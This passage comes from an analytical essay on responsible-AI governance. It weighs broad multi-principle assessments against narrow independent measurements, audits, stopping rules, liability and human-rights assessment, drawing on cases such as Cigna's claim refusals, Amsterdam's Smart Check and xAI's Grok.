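An overall score can hide a poor result on one principle. Deniz and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B an overall score of 76.3, the plain average of nine results that include 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks and 48.4 for privacy. Weighting the results differently would not necessarily help, because somebody has to choose the weights. When the researchers tried six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare and coding, GPT-4o moved by 13 places in a ranking of 15 models. An organisation that chooses its own weights therefore has a good deal of influence over whether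 it passes.

Proponents can reply that a joint assessment needn't produce a score, and Deniz and colleagues themselves warn against relying on one. Z-Inspection, the method used in Copenhagen, gives neither a score nor a verdict. Setting a minimum for each principle and describing the conflicts in writing seems better than averaging or giving no verdict.

Broad assessment also takes more work, and it can become a longer version of the checklist it was meant to improve on. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks and reduced them to 245. Most are yes/no questions, which the researchers acknowledge risks encouraging a checkbox mentality. The list can keep growing as assessors add detail. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's rules on using sensitive data to test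 for bias into more than a dozen questions, such as whether logs record who opened the data and whether staff can export it. These are reasonable privacy questions, but a vendor could answer all of them well without ever comparing applicants with and without career breaks.

To address this, Lee and colleagues link detailed questions to more general ones, so that the assessor doesn't treat each answer in isolation, and they want evidence for each answer instead of a bare yes. They also don't expect anyone to use the whole question bank at once, and selected 42 questions for one set of company assessments. These are sensible improvements, but the evidence must be able to show a bad result, which a training certificate, for example, can't.

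The assessor also has a lot of discretion in choosing 42 of the 245 questions and in judging the answers. If the organisation chooses both the questions and the system to be assessed, it can arrange a flattering assessment without saying anything false. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who work on AI in law, government and civil society. The interviewees' concerns included companies documenting their most praiseworthy models and leaving out the truly risky ones. These are perceptions rather than measurements, but companies have an obvious incentive to document selectively.

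*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) may be the most thoughtful defence of breadth. It argues that engineers naturally concentrate on the harms one product can do, and on familiar topics such as bias and privacy. Other harms, such as those to people's relationships or to political life, come from many systems acting together, so nobody feels responsible for them. The paper proposes an impact assessment that is broad but practical, repeated over time, and open to the people affected. It admits that understanding how all these issues depend on one another can be "enormously difficult", and that organisations already have more tools than they can sort through.

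### Would it have changed the six cases?

A broad assessment can mean covering every principle, examining how the principles interact, or studying the whole system in its setting. For each case, the table lists whether any of these would probably have helped, and which narrow measurement might have worked as well.

| Case | Covering every principle | Examining interactions | Studying the setting | Narrow independent measurement |
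|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring audits | No, because the fairness test itself was weak | A little, by showing how privacy leaves gaps in the data | Yes, by looking at employers' real cut-offs | Selection rates from each employer's own records |
| Cigna's refusals | No | No, because the conflict was between oversight and cost | Yes, by looking at what doctors saw and how fast they worked | Independent doctors decide a sample of refusals again, using the full file |
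| xAI's Grok | Yes, if it led to a test | No | Perhaps, by considering how people use X | A few hundred obvious requests to the image editor |
| EU AI Act (the invented CV tool) | The Act already requires it | The Act already requires it | Perhaps, if applicants mentioned career breaks | Selection rates for many groups, on real applications |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city largely did this | Partly, by showing that the correction for nationality hurt parents | Yes, if the Participation Council could have stopped the project | A pilot, which the city ran |
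| Copenhagen's emergency calls | The assessment did this | The assessment did this | The assessment did this, and it found problems with consent and legal status | A randomised trial, which the researchers ran |

Assessing all the principles together would have helped most at xAI, whose safety framework neglected privacy and harm to individuals, but only if the assessment had led someone to test the image editor.

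Examining how the principles interact would probably not, by itself, have changed the outcome of any case. The closest case is Amsterdam, where correcting for nationality made things worse for parents, but that was a conflict within fairness rather than between principles.

Studying the setting has the strongest record. Anyone who watched Cigna's directors work, or asked what information they had, could have seen that their signatures meant little. Amsterdam's Participation Council looked at the whole plan and objected almost two years before the city stopped it, but a more thorough assessment would not have given the council any power.

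In most of the cases, a narrow measurement would have exposed the main failure with much less work than assessing all the principles together. Independent doctors could re-review 200 of Cigna's refusals in a few weeks. If they would have paid 40 of them, the estimated error rate would be about 20%, with a range of roughly 15% to 26% to allow for chance. Cigna could dispute the doctors' judgement, but it would be hard to argue that a signature on a refusal was enough to show it was correct.

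This conclusion has two limits. One is that some failures can't be expressed as quantities. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed that callers in Copenhagen did not know about the AI, or settled whether Amsterdam should profile welfare applicants at all.

The other limit is hindsight, since testing for career breaks is easy to recommend once someone has pointed them out. Before a system is in use, an assessor has to choose a few measurements out of thousands, and talking to a wide range of people is probably a good way to choose them. Broad assessment may therefore be most valuable for deciding what to measure, though it works less well as a substitute for measuring.

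### A study of 12 organisations

The best recent evidence for studying the setting comes from *Beyond technical adequacy* (2025), an article in the journal *Evaluation* that follows 12 organisations putting AI systems into use with help from a mentoring programme. The researchers interviewed 18 participants, observed 96 hours of mentoring sessions and examined project documents.

One team built an animated figure that translates into sign language. It was 94% accurate in tests, but deaf people in the evaluation pointed out that it signed like someone from a city. The team then found that 78% of the training data came from urban signers. Over the project, the team's list of biases to check for grew from eight kinds to 20. At a European company, a system for finding internal information was 97% accurate, but only 34% of the people concerned were satisfied with it.

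These examples support the idea that users notice problems developers don't think to test, but they don't show that broad assessment prevents harm. The study had no comparison group, and the organisations had volunteered for a programme on responsible AI. Much of the success it reports is that organisations adopted broader evaluation, which is a change in procedure. Some of its numbers are also hard to follow. For example, it reports a habit in 14 of 18 organisations, although only 12 took part.

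The article argues that conventional randomised trials could conflict with its participatory approach because they fix the intervention and the outcomes in advance, and that adaptive trials would be preferable. Its concern about fixing these in advance is fair for a system that changes every month. But if evaluators can change what counts as success during a project, it is hard to tell whether the project succeeded.

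### Other remedies

The main alternatives serve different purposes, so an organisation could sensibly use several together. Independent audits and live trials produce new evidence about a system. Minimum scores and liability attach consequences to existing evidence. Human rights assessment mostly helps decide which harms to look for.

**Setting a minimum for each principle** prevents a high score on one from offsetting a low score on another. The AI Act takes a similar approach, since a high-risk system must meet all seven requirements, but there are no results from the Act yet. The value of a minimum depends on how high it is and how hard the indicator is to fake. xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty, for example, would have offered little protection.

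Some good systems would also fail strict minimums by chance. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each of seven independent tests, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Assessors would need large samples or a second test for borderline results. They would also have to avoid conflicting minimums, which Amsterdam might have set if it had required equality on every measure of fairness.

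The evidence for independent audit is stronger but comes from outside AI. Gujarat's reformed audits reduced pollution, while certification under Responsible Care had no discernible effect. An AI audit is more likely to work if it resembles Gujarat's, with auditors who measure results for the people affected and can't be chosen or dismissed by the company they audit.

A live trial measures what happens when people use the system. Amsterdam and Copenhagen learned from such trials that their systems disappointed. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises planning this kind of evaluation as early as possible. A project can go further with a stopping rule, set before staff have months of work to defend, that specifies which result will end the project.

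The rule has to allow for chance. Suppose Amsterdam had promised to stop if the model wrongly flagged one sex at least 20% more often than the other. If the true rate of wrong flags were 11% for both sexes, a trial with 800 men and 800 women would trigger the rule by chance about one time in five. With 3,200 of each, this would happen about one time in a hundred. But a larger trial exposes more people to a system that may be harming them, so it makes sense to test on past cases first, as Amsterdam did, and to check the results at agreed points during the trial, with a stricter threshold for the early checks.

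Making companies liable for the harm their systems do gives them a reason to look for harm that isn't on any checklist. Burnat and Davidson's model supports this in theory, but the evidence from the cases is discouraging. The patients' case against Cigna will take more than four years to reach trial, and some of them lost their main claims because they did not show that the software had handled their refusals. A rejected job applicant would find it even harder to know there was anything to sue about. Liability would probably work better if companies also had to keep records and disclose them, so that people could find out what had happened to them.

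**Human rights assessment.** *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from international human rights law instead of a company's own principles. The list of rights is long established, and a company can't shorten it to suit a product. Assessors then judge the severity of each risk by how many people it affects, how grave the harm is, and whether anyone can put it right. Grok's images would be severe by all three measures, since they affected a great many people, humiliated them, and were almost impossible to recall once others had copied them, so a framework built this way could hardly have ignored them.

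They base their recommendations on long professional experience, mostly at Google and in consulting, and offer no data on whether such assessments reduce harm. Amsterdam completed such an assessment for Smart Check but still needed a pilot to discover that it could not rule out discrimination.
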